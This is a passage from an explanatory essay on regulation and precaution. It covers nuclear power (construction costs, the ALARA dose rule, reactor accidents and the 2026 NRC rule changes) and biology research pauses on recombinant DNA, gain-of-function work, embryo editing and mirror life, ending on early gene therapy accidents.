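A late rule caused some of the trouble at Vogtle. In 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required protection against aircraft strikes, and Westinghouse had to change the containment building seven years after it had applied for approval. But work also began before engineers had finished the detailed drawings, and builders had lost much of their experience during the long gap in reactor construction. Workers at Vogtle and at an abandoned project in South Carolina placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the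 industry's guidelines assume. Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future* attributes much of Vogtle's cost to one-off problems, which would mean that the next plant will be cheaper. The record of the four standard designs is a reason to doubt this until somebody has built that plant.

### When is a radiation dose low enough?

Rules on routine exposure to radiation have a different problem, which is that they may never stop tightening. They rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. A common estimate is five deaths per 10,000 people for each rem, a unit of radiation dose:

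```
Extra risk of fatal cancer  =  0.0005 × dose in rem

10 millirem a year for 70 years:   0.70 rem,  or about 0.04 percent
25 millirem a year for 70 years:   1.75 rem,  or about 0.09 percent
```

For comparison, an average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

Researchers can't easily test the model at low doses because cancer is so common. If 20 people in 100 would die of cancer without the extra radiation, a study has to be enormous to detect another 0.04 deaths per 100. Two very large studies of radiation workers have so far found that some cancer risks rise roughly in proportion to dose, even at low doses. Critics of the model think the body repairs most damage from small doses, which would make the real risk lower than the model predicts.

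For more than 50 years, the NRC has combined this model with a rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", known as ALARA. An operator who meets the legal limit must still look for reasonable ways to go further below it. A simple example shows why this can continue without end. Suppose 100 workers each receive 1 rem a year, and each new safety measure costs $100,000 a year and halves whatever dose remains. At $13 million per death prevented, the measures are worth:

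| Measure | Total dose avoided per year | Expected deaths prevented per year | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 rem | 0.025 | $325,000 |
| Second | 25 rem | 0.0125 | $162,500 |
| Third | 12.5 rem | 0.00625 | $81,250 |
| Fourth | 6.25 rem | 0.003125 | $40,625 |

The operator should stop after the second measure. But every later measure also prevents some expected harm, so an inspector who only asks whether the dose could be lower will always find something more to demand. The linear model doesn't require these endless reductions. Setting a fixed price for each rem avoided solves the problem, and here the operator should spend up to $6,500 per rem and no more. Setting a dose below which nobody has to do anything would also work.

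The word "reasonably" is a weak substitute for either, because its meaning can change with what a company can afford. In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), the engineer Jack Devanney argues that any invention that makes reactors cheaper lets regulators demand more safety until the savings are gone. The NRC has denied that ALARA works this way. When it rejected petitions to abolish the rule, it said that operators only had to take reasonable measures, not reach the lowest possible dose. But it now says that people have applied ALARA "without a reasonable stopping point".

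### The lives lost because reactors were never built

Cost matters because a utility that doesn't build a reactor usually burns coal or gas instead, and the air pollution kills people. Accidents also discouraged construction, even when they did little direct harm. In March 1979, part of the fuel melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The two million people in the area received an average of 1.7 millirem of radiation, from which the linear model predicts fewer than two cancer deaths.

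Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied the effect of the far worse accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986. They estimate that it led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide by slowing the construction of reactors, though they warn against taking the number literally. They calculated it in three steps:

1. They compared how fast 34 countries added reactors before and after Chernobyl. The average country added 0.301 fewer a year, which comes to 389 missing reactors over 38 years.
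2. They used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020 to see what happened to the air over the nearest city when a nuclear plant opened. Haze fell by more than 15 percent.
3. They converted the cleaner air into longer lives for the people breathing it. One plant saved 816,058 years of life on average, and they multiplied this by 389.

The estimate of how many reactors Chernobyl prevented is doubtful because reactors take so long to build. Most reactors that opened in the late 1980s had been ordered in the 1970s, and American utilities ordered none after 1978. A sharp drop in openings soon after 1986 therefore reflects many decisions made before the accident. France already got most of its electricity from reactors, so it had little room for more.

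The multiplication also applies the benefit of a whole plant, 816,058 years, to each of the 389 reactors. Plants often have two or more reactors, and if the average is two, correcting this error alone halves the total. Makarin and colleagues add that their pollution data begin 15 years after the accident, when a new plant may have replaced more or less fossil fuel than it would have in the 1980s.

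An older estimate suggests that the figure of 816,058 years of life saved per plant is much too high, at least for the United States. A 2010 National Research Council study, cited in Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, found that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. If there were 10,000 such deaths, each ten years early, one reactor would save about 960 years of life annually and would need about 850 years to reach that figure.

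The missing reactors would probably still have saved lives. At the lower rate, 389 reactors added evenly over 38 years would have saved about 7 million years of life. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual cancer deaths range from about 4,000, among the people most exposed, to about 60,000 in total. At 20 years lost per death, the highest estimate comes to 1.2 million years of life. The missing reactors would have had to cause about six more accidents on the scale of Chernobyl to cancel their benefit, and the world has had one in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation.

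This rough comparison leaves out evacuations, abandoned land and the price of the reactors. If the reactors had cost as much as American ones did, spending the same money on cleaning the smoke from coal plants might have saved more lives.

The slowdown also kept older reactors running. Makarin and colleagues cite calculations that an older reactor will suffer serious core damage about 1,000 times in 100 million years of operation, compared with 3 to 60 times for a newer one. Both rates look too low, since five large power reactors have already melted down, about one per 4,000 years of reactor operation. But engineers agree that newer designs are safer, so restraint on building them left people exposed to more dangerous reactors.

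Nuclear power's competitors exploited the fear that followed Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil fuel companies increased their campaign donations by about 40 percent relative to other companies in the election cycle of the accident. After the accident, members of Congress who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions made more speeches against nuclear power but did not become more vocal about health or clean air in general. This supports Thierer's claim that established companies exploit fear of new technologies, though some of the donations may have gone to politicians who were turning against nuclear power anyway.

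### Three Mile Island and the inventions that never came

Other researchers blame the earlier accident, at Three Mile Island, for the American halt. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) compares the United States with a weighted mix of other countries whose nuclear industries had grown similarly before 1979. It concludes that America would have about 200 more reactors today if the accident had not happened. It also uses patents to estimate that inventions for getting energy from radioactive materials are now worth about $3 billion less than they would have been.

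Lost inventions are an important part of the harm from delay, because they would have improved later reactors too. But Poberejsky and Gex extrapolate a long way when they estimate that reactors would be about three times as powerful without the accident, and that nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million early deaths. No country has built a reactor anywhere near that size, including those that kept building after 1979.

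American utilities were also losing interest in new reactors before Three Mile Island, as electricity demand grew more slowly than expected and costs rose. About 40 percent of all their reactor cancellations came before the accident. The accident probably made matters much worse. Utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before 1979. But estimates that blame Chernobyl and estimates that blame Three Mile Island include many of the same unbuilt reactors, so adding them together would count those reactors twice.

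Closing a working reactor gives clearer evidence, because its owner has already paid to build it and researchers can see what replaces it. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied Germany's closure of about half its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Power companies burned more fossil fuel and the air became dirtier. Their estimate of the cost to society, as reported by Makarin and colleagues, is €3 billion to €8 billion a year. In an earlier version of the study, they attributed about 1,100 deaths a year to the extra pollution. These figures are more trustworthy than the worldwide totals because they don't depend on guesses about reactors that might have been built.

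### Fukushima: too little precaution, then too much

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake sent tsunami waves of up to 14 metres into the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The plant's sea wall was 5.7 metres high, and most of the plant stood about 10 metres above the sea. The water flooded backup generators in the basements, the cooling systems failed, and three reactors melted down. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and faced similar waves, but it stood higher behind a 14.7-metre barrier. It shut down safely, and people whose homes the tsunami had destroyed took shelter there.

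In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but managers asked for more research instead of protecting the plant. The chairman of the official investigation later called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation and cleanup would cost about $190 billion. Moving some generators uphill and making rooms watertight would have cost a tiny fraction of that. Even if the chance of such a wave had been only 1 in 1,000 over the plant's remaining life, the expected loss would have been about $190 million.

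More than 2,000 people in Fukushima prefecture, many of them elderly, died from the strain of evacuation and its aftermath, while the government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident. Evacuating some areas was sensible, but moving frail patients in a hurry was often more dangerous than keeping them indoors for a few days.

Japan also shut down the rest of its reactors, and electricity prices rose as utilities imported fuel. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that the higher prices led people to use less heating, causing at least 1,280 additional deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014. Checking the other plants for flood risk was clearly worthwhile, but keeping a reactor closed for years after it had passed was much harder to justify.

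Germany cancelled planned extensions for its reactors three days after the Fukushima accident. Within three months, it had set a date for closing all of them, before investigators had established what went wrong. German reactors did not face tsunamis. A pause to inspect their backup power might have revealed faults, but permanent closure gave up the benefit of any reactor that would have passed.

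### America rewrites its rules

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to completely revise its regulations and to reconsider ALARA and the linear model. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives the deadlines as nine months for proposals and 18 months, or 23 November 2026, for final rules. Several proposals missed the first deadline, including the one on radiation, which came out on 1 July 2026.

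The July proposal would drop ALARA. *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) explains that operators would instead take specific actions at specific doses. For example, they might have to train workers who could receive 100 millirem a year and give personal monitors to those who could receive 500. Operators could also weigh costs against benefits before reducing a dose already within the limit, which would give them a stopping point that ALARA lacked.

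McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, saying that the standards for exposure "are not changing". The basic annual limits would stay the same, but the proposal loosens other rules. A worker could receive 10 rem in one year, twice the annual limit, if the five-year average stayed below 5 rem. The constraint on radioactive material released into the environment would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people living near nuclear sites could receive higher doses. The NRC estimates that someone exposed to 25 millirem a year for 70 years would face a 0.09 percent risk of fatal cancer, up from 0.04 percent under the current constraint.

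Two radiation specialists who spoke to Nuclear News support parts of the change but doubt others. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University, who favours a graded approach, thinks workers should get monitors at 100 millirem and worries that workers will know less about their exposure. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University says ALARA has been "consistently misinterpreted" but also that the NRC ignored important studies supporting the linear model. He adds that today's very low releases make it easy to rebut claims that nuclear plants harm their neighbours.

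The NRC expects the proposal to save the industry $9.53 million a year. The rule also covers hospitals and laboratories, but even if all the savings went to the country's roughly 95 reactors, each reactor would save only about $100,000 a year. Bahadori thinks higher pay for worried workers could cancel out that saving. So ending ALARA won't make existing plants much cheaper to run. Nieh expects companies designing small reactors to benefit more, because they would know exactly what the rules require. In July the NRC hoped to finish the rule within months, and the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA.

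The NRC also finalised its first major reactor rule under the order in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Companies can now support an application with test results from demonstration reactors that the Energy Department or the military has authorised. They must identify any differences between the demonstration and the commercial plant that could affect safety. Guidance on how to do this took effect on 23 November, as Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) reports. Regulators similarly used evidence from one setting to justify wider use when they let twin-engine jets fly further from airports. The new rule will work well if regulators examine the differences closely, since a few demonstration reactors produce far less evidence than millions of flights.

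A rule announced on 12 November narrows the work of the independent committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety. The committee will concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technology and other important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This should save time on familiar designs, but somebody has to recognise that a feature is new and important before the committee sees it. That judgement can be wrong, as it was with Boeing's MCAS software, which escaped close scrutiny because it looked minor.

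The largest changes may come from a 553-page proposal on reactor licensing, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes as possibly the most consequential in a generation. Faster decisions would help because companies pay staff and interest while they wait, but the history of construction costs suggests that stable rules would help more. A plant started in 2027 may still be under construction in the early 2030s. If a later government reverses these changes and applies its own rules to half-built plants, it will bring back one of the worst problems of the 1970s.

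### Why aviation and nuclear power diverged

Flying became very safe and cheap under strict rules, while American nuclear power stopped growing. The most obvious reason is that reactor builders spread the cost of approval over few copies. NuScale, an American company, spent about $500 million getting its first small reactor design approved, or $50 million per reactor if it builds ten. Reactor builders also face a new site, and often a new workforce, each time, while aircraft workers repeat the same job in the same factory.

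Aircraft makers also normally know the rules when they apply to have a design certified. If the FAA later orders a repair, mechanics can often make it on every aircraft of that type during scheduled maintenance. American reactor builders in the 1970s had to meet new requirements during construction, and because their plants differed, a solution for one might not work at another.

Aviation regulators also had better evidence. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so problems such as worn parts and confused crews usually show up long before they cause a crash. Reactor accidents are too rare to provide this kind of evidence, so nuclear regulators had to imagine what could go wrong and add protection against each possibility, with little feedback on which precautions were worth their cost. But operators learned to run plants better. American reactors produced about 60 percent of their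 maximum output until 1985 and about 90 percent by 2000, which raised the electricity they generated by half without requiring new reactors. Later research attributed part of the gain to competition between electricity companies and found no sign that it made the plants less safe.

People crossing an ocean still fly when safety measures raise fares, because they have no good alternative, but a utility can build a coal or gas plant instead of a nuclear one. Coal companies did not have to pay for most of the deaths their smoke caused, while nuclear companies had to pay to prevent deaths that were far less likely. Regulating nuclear power more strictly than coal, even though coal was more dangerous, pushed utilities toward coal.

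An accident at one nuclear plant also does more damage to the rest of its industry than a plane crash does to aviation. After the 737 MAX crashes, airlines kept flying other models. Chernobyl turned voters against Western reactors too, even though its reactor was a Soviet type that no Western country used for commercial power and lacked the kind of containment building that Western reactors had. Germany closed plants in response to the Fukushima accident, so German reactor owners lost their business because of a mistake by TEPCO, the Japanese plant's operator, as the commercial argument for caution predicts.

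## Pauses agreed by biologists: do they hold, and do they end?

Germany began closing its reactors in March 2011 with a three-month moratorium. The seven oldest shut down under it and never restarted. Critics of restraint fear that pauses will either become permanent, as this one did, or collapse once somebody ignores them. Biologists have tried several pauses since 1974. One held and ended within a year, but the later ones have gone less smoothly.

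### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and infect people, and Berg put the experiment off. By 1973 the technique was easy enough for many laboratories to use.

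In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and those that would add DNA from animal viruses. The 11 signatories included several people who had developed the technique. They wanted the pause to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions", and they proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

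Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed". That can only mean that no breach is known, since outsiders could not inspect secret laboratories such as those of the Soviet weapons programme.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, along with lawyers and journalists. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that most participants were more excited about doing the work than worried about its dangers. They had little new evidence about the hazards, but they agreed on a way to proceed without it, which was to match the containment to the estimated risk:

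- Physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed cabinets and airlocks.
- Biological containment meant using bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory.
- The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Researchers could now study the hazard, and in one experiment NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into weakened bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other researchers found that the standard laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut. NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1978 onward and by the early 1980s had exempted most experiments. The first medicine made with the technique, human insulin, reached American patients in 1982.

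In the inequality, d was close to zero during the seven-month moratorium, because hardly anyone was testing for the danger. The pause was useful because it gave scientists time to agree on containment, which kept L small while they investigated, as flying low over sand did for the Wright brothers.

The guidelines set some researchers back more than the moratorium had. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on human insulin to a secure British military laboratory, where contamination ruined the experiment. The company Genentech used an artificial copy of the gene, which the rules treated more leniently, and made human insulin first. A year earlier, a team in San Francisco had broken the rules by using materials that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and started again. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) writes that people who use insulin should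 be grateful for Asilomar as well as for genetic engineering. That gives Asilomar too much credit, since companies would probably have made insulin without it.

### Was the danger imagined?

Some scientists came to think they had frightened the public over nothing. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, was soon among the most scornful. Berg was less sure. In a 1977 television interview quoted by Distillations, a history of science magazine, he said the pause had been right at the time but he didn't know whether he would do it again.

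Researchers have since done the deferred kinds of experiment many times without causing the epidemics that some people feared. But nobody knew this in 1974, and a precaution can be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. This one was a small sacrifice because it delayed only a few kinds of experiment, by seven months.

Other critics say the scientists were mainly protecting themselves from outside regulation. The organisers limited the Asilomar discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people. Congress later considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research and passed none. *Taking responsibility*, a 2025 article for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, argues that this kind of self-government protected scientists' freedom for a while but eventually led to "reactive distrust".

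Cambridge, Massachusetts, provides some evidence on whether outsiders would have done worse. In 1976 its city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents, none of them specialists in the field, to study the question. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards, and the halt ended after about seven months. One city can't show what Congress would have done, but these residents learned enough to reach a sensible decision.

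Cohen (2025) reports in *Fifty years after ‘Asilomar,’ scientists meet again to debate biotech’s modern-day threats* that about 75 people at the anniversary meeting held a "burial ceremony" on the beach at Asilomar for the original conference. The rules that came out of that conference are still in force, but in August NIH (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research".

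### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research here means work that gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Supporters hope to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start one. The dispute became public in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Bird flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days. Yandell notes in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the pause lasted a year, until January 2013.

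In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It acted a few months after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause initially affected 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions.

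The government used the time to commission a study of about 1,000 pages on risks and benefits. The study could compare altered viruses with natural ones, but it couldn't estimate how often an accident would start a pandemic, because laboratories kept such poor records of human error. A longer pause would not have helped with this unless somebody had started collecting those records.

The pause ended in December 2017, after three years and two months. Under NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), officials from across the US health department would review the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them. Three years of discussion had produced this review process but had not settled whether the experiments were worth their risk. Francis Collins, then NIH director, said the change was not particularly significant. Marc Lipsitch,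 an epidemiologist and critic of the research, called it "a small step forward" but thought the review should reject such experiments altogether.

Nobody has shown that a laboratory broke the pause, but people have long disputed what it covered. An NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, supported work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not apply to this work, on the condition that EcoHealth stop and report at once if an altered virus grew much better than the original. NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report one such result promptly. Critics think the pause should have covered the work from the start. The pause also excluded privately funded experiments, which Lipsitch wanted to include.

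The safety record can't easily settle the argument either. If each laboratory doing this work had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic, ten of them would still have about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. Recombinant DNA researchers could learn from experiments on mice that their fears were exaggerated, but no comparable experiment measures how often people make mistakes over decades.

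### A second halt since 2025

The question returned after Covid-19, which some people believe came from a laboratory. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order also told officials to revise or replace a stricter review policy that was due to take effect the next day. They had 120 days to do so, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). They missed the deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

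The new policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that could cause serious harm to society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. An independent body will review borderline proposals. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal money for life sciences research for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded work, but institutions that receive federal money must report it.

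The suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new reviews. The guidance was due in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. A finding that a suspended project is safe would not end the suspension sooner.

Some of the suspended projects seem unlikely to cause a pandemic. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, says that NIH is keeping 40 projects on hold and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others study antibodies without using the pathogen directly.

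Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy's wording is so vague that agencies could apply it too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results. A scientist who could lose five years of funding has good reason to avoid any experiment close to what the policy bans, so the policy may also stop research that it allows.

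### Editing the genes of future children

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, so the resulting children can pass the change to their descendants. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 said it would be irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy until they had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. At the next summit, in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the following year.

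The medical case was very weak. The father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent him from passing it on by treating his sperm. He Jiankui's own data suggested that he had not produced the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and that the edits differed between cells.

A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui in 2019 of practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he served three years in prison and has returned to gene editing research without government support. Nobody has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since. His imprisonment may have deterred others, but few people had a good reason to try, and the technique remains unreliable.

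In March 2019 CRISPR specialists and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on human germline editing, 45 years after Berg's own letter. They suggested a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide whether to allow specific uses. A country would first have to give public notice, openly examine the reasons for the use and establish that its people broadly agreed. The proposed moratorium covered only editing that led to a pregnancy, so laboratory studies of embryos could continue, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*.

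Some scientists opposed the call. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR, preferred strict regulation because she thought an indefinite moratorium offered no route to responsible use. Governments never adopted the global moratorium, although many already had their own bans.

In May 2025 three organisations representing scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year halt to heritable genome editing. The call has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*), and the United States, much of Europe and many other countries already prohibit the practice (Flinn, 2025, *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*). The organisations also have a commercial reason to discourage it, because their members treat patients with therapies whose effects are not inherited, and a scandal about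 edited babies could turn the public against those therapies too.

Companies now want to enter the field. Preventive, based in San Francisco, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), a joint statement from the same three organisations, rejected the claim that "the technology is ready".

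Research on embryos supports their caution. A June 2026 report listed by ISCT, one of the three organisations, found that base editing, a more precise form of CRISPR, corrected some mutations in human embryos and created others. A pause needs this kind of evidence because it can reveal a flaw before anyone is born with it. Waiting also does little harm to most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease, since they can have embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. For the few couples who can't, c is much higher.

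It isn't clear what would end the halt. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, oppose any use for "at least" ten years, but also ask for a moratorium until strong ethical and legal rules exist. A country could reach the ten-year mark without those rules, or have them in place within five years. People could also reasonably disagree for decades about whether society has agreed, since that can't be tested the way scientists test whether an edit is accurate.

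### Mirror life

The newest pause concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each major type. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might fail to attack it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants, and nobody could recall it.

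In December 2024, 38 scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, called for a halt to work on creating mirror bacteria in a warning published in *Science* with a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Some of them had once wanted to make such organisms. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had received a grant to work toward a mirror cell but gave up the project after discussing the risks with colleagues. According to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, synthetic biologists became less enthusiastic after talking to people in other fields.

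Nearly 100 people at the 2025 Asilomar anniversary then signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The American policy of July 2026 went further, and its funding ban covers creating mirror organisms.

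This is the strong precautionary principle, and it has fewer drawbacks here than usual. Mirror molecules may be useful as drugs because they last longer in the body, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. So people give up little by not creating mirror organisms, which meets one of Gardiner's conditions for using maximin. That would change if a mirror organism offered a large benefit that chemistry couldn't match.

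It is harder to decide which steps towards a mirror organism should be off limits. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins as possible key steps. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who builds mirror enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that research on mirror molecules should continue because mirror organisms are still far off. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that they are 10 to 30 years away. Banning every step now would stop useful chemistry, but waiting until only the last step remains would make the ban much easier to break.

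The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, followed by government action. There is time to take these steps, and scientists can use that time to study how immune cells respond to mirror molecules without making anything that reproduces. They may never be able to prove that a whole mirror organism would be harmless. The pause would then become permanent, which its supporters would consider a good result.

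### Why the first pause ended and the others haven't

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Heritable editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who called it** | Scientists in the field | US government | Scientists, then industry groups | Scientists, some of whom had pursued it |
| **What would end it** | Agreement on safe methods | A new review policy | Time, safety and public agreement | Proof that it would be safe |
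| **Known breaches** | None | None proven | He's experiment, before the formal calls | None |
| **State in late 2026** | Ended in 1975 | Ended in 2017, partly reimposed in 2025 | Continuing | Continuing |

Berg and his colleagues wanted to use recombinant DNA themselves, so they had a strong reason to find safe rules quickly. They also faced little commercial pressure. Herbert Boyer, another signatory, co-founded Genentech in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. Most of the people who could do the work knew each other and depended on a few public funders. A private clinic with a rich backer could now attempt heritable editing regardless of what NIH or other scientists think.

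Whether a pause ended probably also depended on its exit condition. Scientists could hold a meeting and write containment rules within months, whereas nobody can say exactly when a society has agreed to gene-edited children. But meeting the condition doesn't by itself settle the underlying dispute. The 2014 pause ended with a new review policy, and the government stopped the work again less than eight years later. Recombinant DNA research continued partly because later experiments showed that the danger was small.

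These explanations fit the four cases, but many others might too. Suppose a researcher lists ten features unrelated to success, each as likely to be present in a case as absent. Each feature has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in the 1974 pause and in none of the other three, so the chance that at least one of the ten fits this pattern is about 48 percent. The four cases are also famous, and histories are much less likely to include calls for a pause that everybody ignored. Counting those calls might show that most proposed pauses never begin.

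## Gene therapy and engineered crops: does an accident or a ban do the longer damage?

Supporters of caution warn that one accident can set back a whole field, and critics warn that a ban can do the same. Gene therapy and engineered crops both grew out of recombinant DNA, so they allow a rough comparison. Gene therapy killed a volunteer in 1999 and then gave several children leukaemia. Engineered crops have had no comparable disaster, but governments and courts in many countries have kept farmers from planting them.

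### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy puts a working gene into a patient's cells, usually inside a modified virus called a vector. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old whose liver lacked an enzyme that clears ammonia from the blood, joined an early safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* notes that he had a mild form of the disease, which diet and drugs controlled, so he stood to gain little. The researchers had chosen adult volunteers after an ethicist advised them that parents of dying babies could not freely consent to their children's participation.

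On 13 September doctors gave Gelsinger 38 trillion virus particles. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

Earlier tests had revealed the danger, but the results didn't reach the people who could have acted on them. According to *Is Malaysia Ready for Human Gene Editing*, three monkeys had died of a clotting disorder and severe liver inflammation after similar injections, and earlier patients had suffered dangerous side effects. Nobody told Gelsinger about either. Liver damage in earlier patients should have paused the trial, but the FDA did not receive prompt reports of it. The team also underestimated the virus's strength because they had stored it for 25 months, and they treated Gelsinger although his ammonia level was above the trial's limit.

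Financial interests may have contributed. Gelsinger's family sued. *Legal liabilities in research* describes their claim that the university was to receive a stake in Genovo, the company sponsoring the research, and that Gelsinger did not know this. James Wilson, who ran the university's gene therapy institute, had founded Genovo. The family settled before trial, so no court decided whether these interests had influenced anyone.

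In January 2000 the FDA suspended all the institute's human trials. Researchers running similar trials elsewhere then sent 652 overdue reports of serious problems to NIH.

### The children who developed leukaemia

Around the same time, doctors in Paris and London were treating babies who had SCID-X1, an inherited disease that leaves a child with almost no immune system. They removed bone marrow cells, added the missing gene with a virus that inserts itself into a cell's DNA, and returned the cells to the child.

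*Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches* reports that 18 of the 20 patients survived, most with good long-term immunity. But six developed leukaemia between 2 and 14 years after treatment, and one died of it. In most cases the virus had inserted itself near *LMO2*, a gene that can cause cancer, and switched it on. Scientists had widely discussed this danger before the trials, according to *Murine Leukemias with Retroviral Insertions at Lmo2*, but nobody had seen it happen in a patient.

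The FDA halted American trials of this type in January 2003, after the second case. Its advisers met at the end of February, and the agency eased the halt in April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*. The advisers recommended limiting the SCID-X1 treatment to children without a good alternative. This was sensible because a transplant from a matched sibling was safer, and most children who got neither treatment died before the age of two.

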